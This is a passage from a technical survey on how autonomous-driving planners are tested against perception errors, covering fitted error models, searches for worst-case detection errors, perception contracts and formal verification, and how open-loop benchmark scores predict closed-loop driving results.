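*E* is the error. The plus sign is loose notation, because a missed object disappears from the list. In the notation of the first section, the model takes the state *s* and approximates *h*(*g*(*s*, *e*)). Its input does not include *e*, the light, rain and dirt that affect the sensors. Unless the developer adds these conditions as inputs, they can influence the result only through the recordings used to fit the model.

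To build their own model, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the nuScenes recordings. They divided the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and sorted the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated seven numbers: five that describe the errors in distance and direction, the probability that a detected object stays detected, and the probability that a missed one reappears.

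Those last two numbers let the model reproduce long runs of misses. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that after a miss, the detector has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian again in the next frame. To keep the overall miss rate at 10%, it must have about a 1.1% chance of a miss in the frame after a detection. The chance of ten misses in a row, which would leave the planner without the pedestrian for ten frames, is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%.

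Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for a front camera alone, for lidar alone, and for camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo's planner in closed loop, 500 times for each model and scenario. With the camera alone, the car came within a metre of a pedestrian crossing the road in 99.2% of runs. With lidar alone or all three sensors, it never came that close. The camera model's position errors were so large that the planner did not detect the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. No vehicle combines Apollo's software with the sensors that recorded nuScenes, so these results describe a hypothetical car.

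### A pedestrian behind a truck

In *CoPEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2022) had already simulated a scene similar to the one with the delivery van. A pedestrian hidden by a parked truck starts to cross at 1 metre per second when the car, travelling at about 10 metres per second, is 20 metres away. The car passed safely in all 500 runs with the true object list, which includes the hidden pedestrian, and in 426 with an error model.

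They set this model by hand instead of fitting it to data. The chance of detecting a person equalled the share of the person visible from the car, and positions had a random error of about a metre. They adjusted the scenario so that a car with correct positions would nearly always stop in time and one with large perception errors would sometimes fail to. The loss of 15 percentage points therefore shows that a test on pre-parsed inputs can miss failures caused by perception errors, but it does not estimate how often such failures happen on a road.

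An error model can also add delay by giving the planner a slightly old object list. When 20 outside sensors shared their detections with the car without delay, the car passed in 499 of 500 runs. When the combined list arrived a second late, the car passed in 323, fewer than it did without the outside sensors. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it never passed.

### Comparing the model with its detector

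Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Fully checking a model fitted to real recordings would require tests with a physical car. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) avoided such tests in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* by using simulated lidar throughout. They could then run the same planner in CARLA with a lidar detector, with an error model of it, or with true positions.

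In the first test, the car follows a faster vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The table compares the detector with four substitutes. The last column gives the average distance between the car's position and its position in the run with the detector. It is expressed as a percentage of the same distance when the planner had true positions.

| Input to the planner | Hardest braking (100% = full) | Time of hardest braking | Distance from the detector run |
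|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 100% | 13.5 s | 0% |
| Neural error model (misses and position errors) | 100% | 13.5 s | 8% |
| Simple model of misses, exact positions | 52% | 15.8 s | 32% |
| Random position and speed errors, no misses | 38% | 19.0 s | 98% |
| True positions | 9% | 19.9 s | 100% |

With true positions, the car never braked at more than a tenth of full strength, so a structured test would have shown nothing alarming. Random errors in position and speed hardly changed the car's path. Sadeghi and colleagues think this is because missed detections, which delay braking, mattered most in this scenario. A tester who added only position noise would have concluded that the planner was robust to perception errors.

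The neural error model was also nearly 20 times faster than the detector with simulated lidar, taking 0.09 seconds per frame instead of 1.64. Both ran on an ordinary laptop processor. Detectors usually run on graphics processors, which would narrow the difference.

The second test used another lidar detector, CenterPoint, and about 100 times as much driving on the CARLA leaderboard.

| Input to the planner | Collisions with vehicles | Median time between collisions | Average route completion |
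|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 60 | 41 s | 81.9% |
| Error model | 63 | 63 s | 93.9% |
| True positions | 23 | 471 s | 91.4% |

Tests with the error model produced nearly the same number of collisions as tests with the detector, while tests with true positions produced fewer than half as many. The error model was wrong about route completion, however. The detector's errors lowered completion by almost 10 points compared with true positions, but the simulated errors raised it.

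This is because the error model simulates missed and misplaced objects but not false ones. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planner and kept the car from finishing. Piazzoni and colleagues' fitted model also leaves out false objects. False objects are harder to model because their causes, such as lamp posts, are often missing from the list of road users that the model takes as input.

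The error model was also trained on drives from the same benchmark, so the close match in collisions may not hold on other roads. A similar total doesn't show that the error model caused the same collisions as the detector. It could have reached 63 by missing many of the detector's collisions and adding others.

### Five kinds of noise and two planners

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, checked the collisions one scenario at a time. They worked at Uber's self-driving division and used 1,000 of its recorded drives for testing. Their target was PnPNet, a system that detects road users from lidar data and a map and forecasts their movement over the next three seconds. They gave a planner either PnPNet's real output or the output of one of five models:

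- No noise: the true positions and the true future movements.
- Gaussian noise: random errors of the same typical size for every object, with some objects removed at random to match PnPNet's average miss rate.
- Mixture noise: the same approach, but with several overlapping bell curves fitted to PnPNet's actual errors, because a forecast can go wrong in several distinct ways (a car may turn or go straight on).
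- Per-object noise: a small neural network that predicts the errors and the chance of a miss from each object's size, position and movement.
- Scene-aware noise: a larger network that receives a bird's-eye picture of the whole scene, including the map and the areas hidden from the car. Only this model can add false objects.

The two planners tested were ACC (adaptive cruise control), which follows the vehicle ahead, and PLT, a learned planner that chooses both a manoeuvre and a path. The test was open loop because the data were recorded drives.

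Let *R*₊ be the set of scenarios in which the planner collides when it receives PnPNet's real output, and *S*₊ the set in which it collides when it receives simulated output. Wong and colleagues report two scores:

recall = |*R*₊ ∩ *S*₊| / |*R*₊|

overlap = |*R*₊ ∩ *S*₊| / |*R*₊ ∪ *S*₊|

Recall is the share of collisions occurring with the perception system's real output that the simulation reproduces. It is not affected by false alarms, which are scenarios that end in a collision only with simulated output, so a useless model that produced a collision in every scenario would have a recall of 100%. Overlap, by contrast, falls as false alarms increase.

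The two scores together give the number of false alarms. Take 100 scenarios with a real-output collision, and let *r* be the recall, *o* the overlap and *F* the number of false alarms. The simulation reproduces 100*r* collisions, and the two sets together contain 100 + *F* scenarios. So *o* = 100*r*/(100 + *F*), and

*F* = 100(*r*/*o* − 1)

For PLT with Gaussian noise, for example, *F* is 100 × (92.7/34.5 − 1), or about 169. The false alarms in the table are calculated this way from the published scores.

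| Noise model | PLT: recall | PLT: overlap | PLT: false alarms per 100 | ACC: recall | ACC: overlap | ACC: false alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 52.9% | 10 | 32.4% | – | – |
| Gaussian | 92.7% | 34.5% | 169 | 96.7% | 36.5% | 165 |
| Mixture | 93.6% | 25.2% | 271 | 96.7% | 36.5% | 165 |
| Per object | 63.6% | 57.6% | 10 | 66.3% | 58.6% | 13 |
| Scene-aware | 74.3% | 65.1% | 14 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 21 |

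(The overlap published for ACC without noise is higher than its recall. By definition this is impossible, so there is no usable figure.)

Testing with perfect input missed about two-fifths of PLT's collisions and two-thirds of ACC's. Some of the missed collisions came from wrong forecasts and others from wrong detections, but the scores do not separate the two.

Gaussian noise achieves high recall largely by causing too many collisions, and nearly two-thirds of PLT's collisions under it did not occur with PnPNet's real output. For every 100 collisions PLT had with real output, it had 261 with Gaussian noise, 68 with perfect input and 88 with the scene-aware model. The last total is fairly accurate, although 14 of the 88 are false alarms and the model misses 26 of the original 100.

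High recall could still be useful if false alarms were easy to weed out. They are for a recorded drive, because the developer can run the real perception system on its sensor data. But these models are attractive partly because an engineer can sketch a new scenario in a few minutes, and a sketched scenario has no sensor data for checking whether a collision is a false alarm.

The mixture model fitted the overall distribution of PnPNet's errors more closely than Gaussian noise did, but it produced even more false alarms for PLT. Both models put errors on the wrong objects. On validation data, PnPNet found 94% of vehicles, 78% of pedestrians and 62% of cyclists. A model that removes cyclists at random will often remove one in plain view just ahead of the car, whereas a real detector is more likely to miss one who is far away or half hidden. As in the worked example in the first section, the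 result depends on which cases the errors affect.

Random noise is unrealistic, like the altered feature vectors in malware research. It gives the planner object lists that the real detector would be very unlikely to produce for that scene. A planner adjusted to cope with them might become too cautious without becoming safer.

The planned paths support the same conclusion as the overlap scores. Three seconds ahead, PLT's path with scene-aware noise differed from its path with PnPNet's real output by 5.6 cm on average, compared with 9.5 cm without noise and 15.9 cm with Gaussian noise. For ACC, the differences were 17.6, 25.2 and 79.9 cm respectively, so by this measure Gaussian noise was worse than no noise in both cases.

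### Searching for the worst plausible errors

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) models the errors that three camera-based detectors (DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR) make on nuScenes. Like Wong and colleagues' scene-aware model, it uses the whole scene, but unlike that model, it can produce many different error patterns for the same scene. It assigns a short list of numbers to each real object and to a fixed number of possible false detections. Changing those numbers changes the errors, and the model learns which values are typical for each scene. Because it processes all the objects together, it can reproduce linked errors, such as a detector reporting one car twice at different distances.

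The planner in these tests was a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate version on each detector's output, so each version was trained on the kinds of errors it would face in testing. They measured how often each planner's path hit something within three seconds, first using the detector's real output and then the error model's most typical output. Next, they searched for the error pattern most likely to cause a collision, keeping each number in the pattern within one, two or three standard deviations of its typical value.

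| Detector | Real detections | Typical simulated errors | Worst errors, 1 s.d. | Worst errors, 2 s.d. | Worst errors, 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The simulated collision rates are within 0.2 percentage points of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it only compares totals, so the collisions may have occurred in different scenes. The search increased the collision rate most for BEVFormer, by 85% over the rate with typical simulated errors. That is a rise of less than 3 percentage points, and the search found no collision in almost 94% of scenes.

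Many of the failures involved sudden braking, or acceleration in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned a bias toward driving straight ahead, which human drivers do most of the time.

This test is also open loop, so the car never drives the planned path. A real car would plan again a fraction of a second later and might correct the mistake, or might already be too close to another vehicle. The table therefore gives rates of bad plans, and the same planner's crash rate on a road could be higher or lower.

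Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, ran a similar search in which the car did follow its plans, but the other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. Before the search, they adjusted the planners until 100 random samples from an error model caused no collision in any scenario. The error model imitated BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data.

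The search still found errors that caused a collision in every scenario. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm were enough. The perception output with these errors scored 0.98 out of 1 on the standard nuScenes measure of detection quality. Most of the harmful outputs scored better than 99% of BEVFusion's real results on a held-out part of nuScenes, so a developer looking only at detection scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

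Passing 100 random samples is limited evidence that a planner avoids collisions. A planner that collides in 1% of runs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a collision, and one that collides in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance.

It is harder to estimate how often the harmful errors would occur on a road. Under the error model, each harmful sequence of errors was about as likely as BEVFusion's ordinary errors, or more likely. But any exact sequence is extremely rare, so the risk depends on the combined probability of all the sequences that cause a collision, which Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate. When they made small random changes to the harmful sequences, the collisions soon disappeared, which suggests that each sequence belongs to a small group, though there could be a great many such groups.

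The results are useful even without a probability, because they reveal particular weaknesses. Some of the harmful sequences misled the tracker by moving a vehicle's reported position a little at a time. An engineer can fix that weakness without working out how often it would cause an error.

### Conditions and errors missing from the data

These studies mostly estimate how a planner performs with ordinary perception errors, which helps with the level gap. Testing robustness also requires knowing how the errors change under a disturbance, and an error model fitted in good weather contains no information about that. Given the same object list on a clear day and in fog, it produces the same kinds of errors.

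In the worked example from the first section, the disturbance made parsing errors more common, and the transfer gap was 9.5 points. An error model fitted only to normal conditions would simulate the same parser accuracy with or without the disturbance, so it would predict a gap of about zero. That prediction could look well supported, because the model might match the real detector perfectly on every drive in its data.

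A developer can make weather one of the error model's inputs. Piazzoni and colleagues did this in an earlier model with hand-set errors, and they list weather among the extensions their fitted model still needs. Fitting the effect of weather would require labelled recordings in each kind of weather and the real detector's output for them. Disturbances of the scene itself are easier to simulate. If a pedestrian steps out half a second later, the true object list changes and the error model's output can change with it, provided that its data included enough similar scenes.

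An error model also describes only one detector. Hanselmann and colleagues had to fit a separate model for each of their three detectors, and a developer would have to fit a new one after any substantial update to the perception software. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that one fitted model can be used to test many planners, which spreads the work of fitting it. But the model can become out of date while the planners are still changing.

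Rare errors are a problem for every version. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours of driving. An error that occurs once in 100 hours on average has only about a 5% chance of appearing in it even once. Piazzoni and colleagues' model had gaps of a more ordinary kind as well. Where a cell around the car contained few objects or none, the fitting method drew its values towards those of the neighbouring cells. This is a reasonable guess for common errors, but a sensor's blind spot could begin exactly at the edge of a cell. Searching for harmful errors helps only in part, since the limits on the search come from the same data. (Researchers who want a guarantee use a set of possible errors in place of random samples, though they still have to show that the set is large enough.)

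All these methods also need an object list to corrupt. Some newer driving systems have none, because their perception part passes the planner learned features, which are large arrays of numbers with no defined meaning. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude systems that learn to drive directly from sensor data, and Hanselmann and colleagues leave learned features to future work. An error model for such a system would have to generate these arrays without labels for what a correct one should contain. Speech assistants that work directly from audio present a similar problem, because they have no transcript where a tester could insert a recogniser's typical mistakes, as is possible with a cascade.

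## Proving safety through a bounded model of perception

Testing a system with randomly sampled perception errors cannot rule out a crash, so some researchers try to prove that the system is safe for every error within certain limits. Engineers have good methods for proving that a controller, the program that steers and brakes, is safe when it receives the vehicle's true position. The researchers aim to extend these proofs to controllers that receive only a camera-based estimate of that position.

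The main obstacle to a proof is the neural network that produces the estimate. A proof needs a precise statement of what each part of the system does, but nobody can define a traffic lane in terms of pixels. The proof therefore uses a simpler description of the network's possible outputs.

### A set of possible estimates

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the perception system with a function *M*(*x*, *e*). Here *x* is the true state, which the first section called *s*, and *e* is the environment. A real perception system returns one estimate, but *M* returns a whole set of them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call *M* a perception contract if it meets two conditions:

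- Correctness: from any state in a chosen safe region, the controller keeps the system in that region, whichever estimate in *M*(*x*, *e*) it receives.
- Conformance: the real perception system's estimate always lies in *M*(*x*, *e*).

If both conditions hold, the real system never leaves the safe region. Researchers can prove correctness because the controller is usually a short program and a few equations describe the vehicle's motion. But they can only measure conformance, by running the perception system on images taken from known positions and counting how often its estimates fall inside the set.

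Suppose *x* is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. The controller tries to halve this distance at every step, but it sees only *x* + error. The next position is

*x*′ = *x* − 0.5(*x* + error) = 0.5*x* − 0.5 × error

If |*x*| ≤ 1 and |error| ≤ 1, each of the two terms is at most 0.5 in size, so |*x*′| ≤ 1. This proves, without using any images, that the car stays within a metre of the centre as long as the errors stay within the bound, in whatever order they come.

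Suppose tests on images show that the perception error is within the bound in 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, ten seconds of driving produces 100 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the bound holds in all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

However, a breach of the bound does not always cause a failure. If the car is at the centre and the error is 1.5, the car moves 0.75 metres to the left and is still in the safe region. If it leaves the region, each later frame with an acceptable error at least halves its distance from the region.

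Two breaches in a row are more dangerous, because a second error of 1.5 would take the same car to 1.125 metres from the centre, outside the region. Suppose breaches still make up 1% of frames, but each breach has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The chance of 100 frames without a breach rises to about 90%, because the breaches are bunched. But each bunch lasts ten frames on average, and ten errors of 1.5 in a row would carry the car almost 1.5 metres from the centre.

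A 99% conformance rate across frames therefore doesn't determine what share of drives are free of breaches. If each drive has 100 frames, that share could be as low as zero, with one breach in every drive, or as high as 99%, with all the breaches in the same few drives, perhaps those in fog.

### Lane keeping with a camera

Hsieh and colleagues applied their method to a simulated electric car. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and other software uses the markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The steering controller uses these two estimates.

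They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and angles up to 15 degrees, and divided these states into cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They used linear regression on LaneNet's estimates to find the centre of each set, which corrects for consistent errors such as always placing the car too far left. An optimizer then searched for the estimate closest to that centre that would make the controller break the safety requirement, and they made the set just small enough to exclude it.

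The size of each set therefore depends on the errors the controller can tolerate, not on the errors LaneNet makes. This guarantees correctness by construction, which Hsieh and colleagues confirmed with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs for all possible inputs. However, LaneNet's estimates may still fall outside the sets.

They published the conformance rates as maps with one rate per cell. In the finest map, which had 160 cells, several cells had rates above 90%, but a band through the middle had very low rates. Coarser maps had lower rates.

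The one-line controller above shows why smaller cells help. A single error bound for all positions up to 1 metre from the centre can be at most 1 metre, because of the cars at the edge. A separate cell for positions within 0.5 metres could allow errors of up to 1.5 metres, so more of the real estimates would fall within the bound.

The band of low rates comes from the safety requirement. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error, a combination of distance and angle, never increase from one step to the next, which is stricter than requiring only that the car stay in its lane. For the one-line controller, the equivalent requirement is |*x*′| ≤ |*x*|, which holds for every perception error up to |*x*| in size. At the centre this allows no perception error, which no real system could achieve.

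Hsieh and colleagues argue that the low conformance rates near the centre matter little, because a car there is already well placed. But a good controller usually keeps the car near the centre, so on the road the car would spend much of its time in the cells with the lowest rates. The researchers' test sampled all positions evenly. They warn against reading a conformance rate as the probability that the system is safe, because states and conditions would occur in different proportions on a real road.

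The rates also depend on the choice of conditions. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, the rates rose, even though LaneNet and the sets were unchanged. They found similar patterns, including the low rates around the centre, with a farm robot that drives between rows of corn and tobacco.

### An aircraft on a runway

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from the failure and work backwards. Their method calculates every starting state from which the worst possible sequence of errors could lead to a failure within a given time. For each state *x*, it computes

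*V*(*x*) = the minimum, over all allowed error sequences and all times, of *l*(state at that time)

where *l* is the distance to the nearest failure state and is zero or negative once the system has failed. If *V*(*x*) is positive, no allowed sequence of errors can cause a failure from *x*. Because this includes sequences in which every error pushes the same way, the method does not assume that frames are independent.

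The main example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline.

Lin and colleagues ran the network on test images from a flight simulator and set bounds that contained a chosen share of its errors. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, they proved 20 seconds of safe taxiing with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe in the worst case. Such a small increase presumably broke the proof because the rarest errors are also the largest.

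The conformance rate is 99.68% on images like those in the test set. If the network processed ten images a second (an invented figure), a 20-second run would use 200 images. If errors were independent, only about 53% of runs would stay within the bounds throughout. Most of the others would probably be safe too, because the worst case requires a series of errors that push the aircraft off the runway.

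The calculation also shows how to improve the controller. Lin and colleagues found other settings that remained safe with bounds covering 99.7% of the errors. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated distance overcorrected and left the runway. One that relied too much on the estimated heading could drift off while it appeared aligned with the centreline.

Lin and colleagues also compared the worst-case calculation with random sampling, using a simulated lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse the longer it drives without headlights. They ran 10,000 drives with random errors from each starting state. These drives missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found, and running more would have helped little because the results had settled after the first 1,000. Random errors probably tend to cancel out, while the harmful sequences keep pushing the rover towards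 an obstacle. They then used the calculation to work out how long the rover could safely leave its lights off.

A failed proof does not always mean the system is unsafe. When a neural network controlled the rover, Lin and colleagues could not calculate the worst case exactly, so they used loose limits on the network's outputs, which enlarged the region they could not prove safe. In a simpler test with one obstacle, the region that an older verification tool marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, for the same controller and perception errors.

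### Estimating the probability of a crash

Worst-case methods are little help with a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle, because in the worst case it misses the obstacle in every frame and the car never brakes. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the probability of a safe outcome.

In the model, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The distance to the obstacle is divided into bins, and the number of times the detector finds the obstacle in each bin gives a confidence interval for the detection rate there. For 95% confidence in all the intervals at once, each interval needs a higher confidence level, which is 99.75% with 20 bins.

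Each interval describes only the average rate in its bin, so it may miss the true rate at a particular distance. Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of a made-up detector that finds an obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres but only 38% at 40 metres. With plenty of data, the interval for a bin covering 30 to 40 metres would be a narrow range around 50%, which would exclude both of those rates. To account for this, they fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much the curve changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on each side. In this example, the widened interval would run from about 26% to 74%.

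A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these intervals with a model of the car's braking. It finds the lowest and highest probability of stopping in time that are consistent with them. The guarantee has the form

with confidence of at least 1 − *α*: *P*(min) ≤ *P*(safe) ≤ *P*(max)

This assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their tests, but they leave the theory to later work.

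They tested the method in CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 data points. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and tried to brake. It crashed in 330 of them, so the measured probability of safety was 34%.

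| Model of the detector | Does the calculated range contain the measured safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Average detection rate in each bin | Never |
| Confidence intervals, not widened | Only with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals taken from the fitted curve | Not with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals, widened | With every bin width tested |

The simplest model, from earlier research, treats the measured detection rates as exact. Its range was wrong every time, even though the rates were measured from 181,000 data points. The widened intervals were reliable but can be too cautious. In tests with the made-up detector, wide bins produced a very broad range of possible safety rates.

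The method also treats each detection as depending only on the current distance, so it does not reproduce long runs of misses, unlike the error model that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the data points were independent, although successive images from the same drive look much alike. In CARLA, the calculated range still contained the measured rate, so these problems did not invalidate the result there.

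### When the environment changes

The main objection to all these guarantees is that, like error models, they reflect only the conditions the researchers sampled. LaneNet's sets, for example, don't guarantee conformance in heavy rain. A larger safety margin would help only if somebody knew how much larger to make it.

Peper and colleagues reply by testing the limits again in the new environment. Their method begins much like the previous one. They divide the possible states into cells, record which estimates the perception system produces in each cell, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with all the intervals. For the original environment, the guarantee is:

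with confidence of at least 1 − *α*, the system succeeds with probability of at least 1 − *β*

Next, they collect data from the new environment and ask how likely it is that its true probabilities lie within the old intervals. Suppose an interval says that the estimate is correct between 60% and 80% of the time in a certain cell. If the estimate is correct in 70 of 100 new images, there is about a 97% chance that the true rate lies in the interval. If it is correct in only 30, there is almost none. This chance is the conformance confidence, 1 − *γ*, and the guarantee for the new environment becomes:

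with confidence of at least 1 − *γ*, the system succeeds with probability of at least 1 − *β*

Both guarantees require a known controller and known physics. The model also resamples the environment's effect at each step, so it does not represent fog that lasts for a whole drive.

For their main test, Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that has to come within 2 units of a target without hitting a wall. The agent knew its own position and received noisy estimates of the target's position rather than camera images. The model checker found a success probability of at least 58%. In four tests in the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the conformance confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They then created ten new environments by shifting the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. The success rate fell to between 50.5% and 2.5%, and the conformance confidence was 0.0000 in every case.

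The method clearly detected these changes, but they were large. Even the smallest shift was greater than the 2-unit distance that counted as success. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether those environments still fell within the original guarantee. An engineer would most need the test in these uncertain cases.

The reported confidence is also weaker than it looks because it is the median over all cells. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few cells with little data can have very low values that poorly represent the system as a whole. But the guarantee requires every cell to conform, and a median of 0.78 means that half the cells have a confidence of 0.78 or less. With 100 independent cells, the chance that all of them conform would be at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million, even in the original environment. The median can therefore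 be used to detect a large change, but not as the 1 − *γ* in the guarantee.

The proven success rate depends heavily on the size of the cells. In a small separate test, the same agent had a proven rate of 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide and 99.98% with cells half a unit wide. With wide cells, the model checker has to allow for movements that the real agent would never make.

Peper and colleagues also tried an image-based task in which a small car must build up speed between two hills to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. They proved a success probability of 99.9% from two starting points, but at both the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near its top speed. They acknowledge that the method scales poorly and that systems with complicated motion are hard to verify.

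Testing conformance in new conditions is still a useful answer to the objection, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. It can also be much easier than a full driving test. To check whether LaneNet's estimates stay within their sets in fog, a tester needs foggy images taken from known positions, but the car does not have to steer itself. If the estimates stay within the sets, the existing proof also covers driving in that fog. Otherwise, the guarantee no longer applies, although the car may still be safe. Passing in one kind of fog does not show that the estimates would stay within their sets in thicker fog, so the objection applies again whenever conditions change.

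### Correcting estimates during the drive

A perception contract can also be used while the car is moving. The true state is unknown then, so Miao and colleagues turn the contract around. Given an estimate *y*, they look for all the states that could have produced it:

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

In the one-line example, an estimate of 0.4 metres with an error of at most 1 metre means that the car is between −0.6 and 1.4 metres from the centre. The correction program picks the most dangerous of these possible states and has the controller act as if it were the true one. For example, if an estimate of 30 metres to the vehicle ahead could correspond to a true distance of 22 to 35 metres, the car brakes as though the distance were 22.

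Calculating this set exactly is difficult, so Miao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it from data. They tested the correction on a simulated cruise-control system that uses cameras to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They report on 45 scenarios, with various weather and roads, in which the original system was unsafe. With the correction, it was safe in 33 of them (73%), and those drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

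The 73% is a recovery rate among known failures, so it does not show how safe the corrected system would be in ordinary driving. Miao and colleagues think the remaining 12 failures may have occurred because the predicted sets did not always contain the true state. For example, if the vehicle ahead is 15 metres away and the set runs from 22 to 35 metres, the car will brake too late even if it assumes the shortest distance in the set.

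## Predicting raw-data results from paired tests

Developers who don't need a proof can try to predict raw-data results from structured tests, then check the predictions on scenarios run with both kinds of input. Some only need to know whether the two tests rank systems in the same order, which is enough to choose between two planners. Others need a particular system's score on raw data, for example to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

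### Perfect ranking, wrong scores

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two tests with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both tests put the systems in the same order.

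Here are three invented systems:

| System | Structured score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 30 |

The rank correlation is 1 and Pearson's correlation is 0.93, yet the structured scores are 30 to 45 points above the raw scores. A Pearson correlation of 1 would not make the scores equal either. If the raw scores were 50, 40 and 30, every structured score would be 40 points too high. A tester could then predict a fourth system's raw score by subtracting 40 from its structured score, but only by assuming that its level gap is the same. If both tests used only undisturbed inputs, neither coefficient shows which system would lose the most points in fog.

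### Correlations between driving benchmarks

Most of the evidence from driving compares open-loop tests with closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests need much less computation because they score one planned path per recorded scene instead of calling the planner again at every step. But errors can build up only in closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, also reports that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives to what the human driver did.

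The simplest open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate score in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. The planner first plans four seconds ahead from a recorded scene. It then plans again from about 12 other positions around the point the human driver had reached after those four seconds, using input prepared in advance. Each path is scored on criteria such as collisions and progress, and scores from the positions closest to the end of the planner's first path count most. The final result is the product of the scores from the two stages. This tests whether a planner can recover from its own deviations, with 13 calls to the planner per scene instead of the 80 in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation.

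Across 83 planners, Pearson's correlation between the pseudo-simulation score and nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89. Without the second stage, it was 0.83, and displacement error hardly correlated with the closed-loop score. The pseudo-simulation scores were typically lower than the closed-loop ones, so the planners were again ranked well even though their scores shifted. All 83 planners received true positions and maps in both tests, since nuPlan supplies parsed input.

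Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, made a similar comparison for systems that drive from sensor data. They collected published scores from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores four-second paths planned from real recordings, and from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls it the default closed-loop benchmark for such systems.

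The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90 (*p* = 0.002), but only eight systems had both. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Bench2Drive scores over seven systems (*p* = 0.43). The scores in their table give −0.14, but neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few systems.

The eight pairs of scores are much less useful for predicting a system's score than for ranking systems. The systems WoTE and Hydra-NeXt differ by 0.3 points on NAVSIM (88.3 and 88.6) but by about 12 points on Bench2Drive (61.7 and 73.9). A straight line fitted to all eight pairs misses the Bench2Drive scores by about 5.4 points on average. For a ninth system, the 95% prediction range would extend about 19 points either side of the line. Some of this error is noise, because one system's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points from run to run.

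SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It ranks third on NAVSIM overall but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation fits poorly with their description of the scoring, since the version they use for these systems reports speed separately from the driving score.

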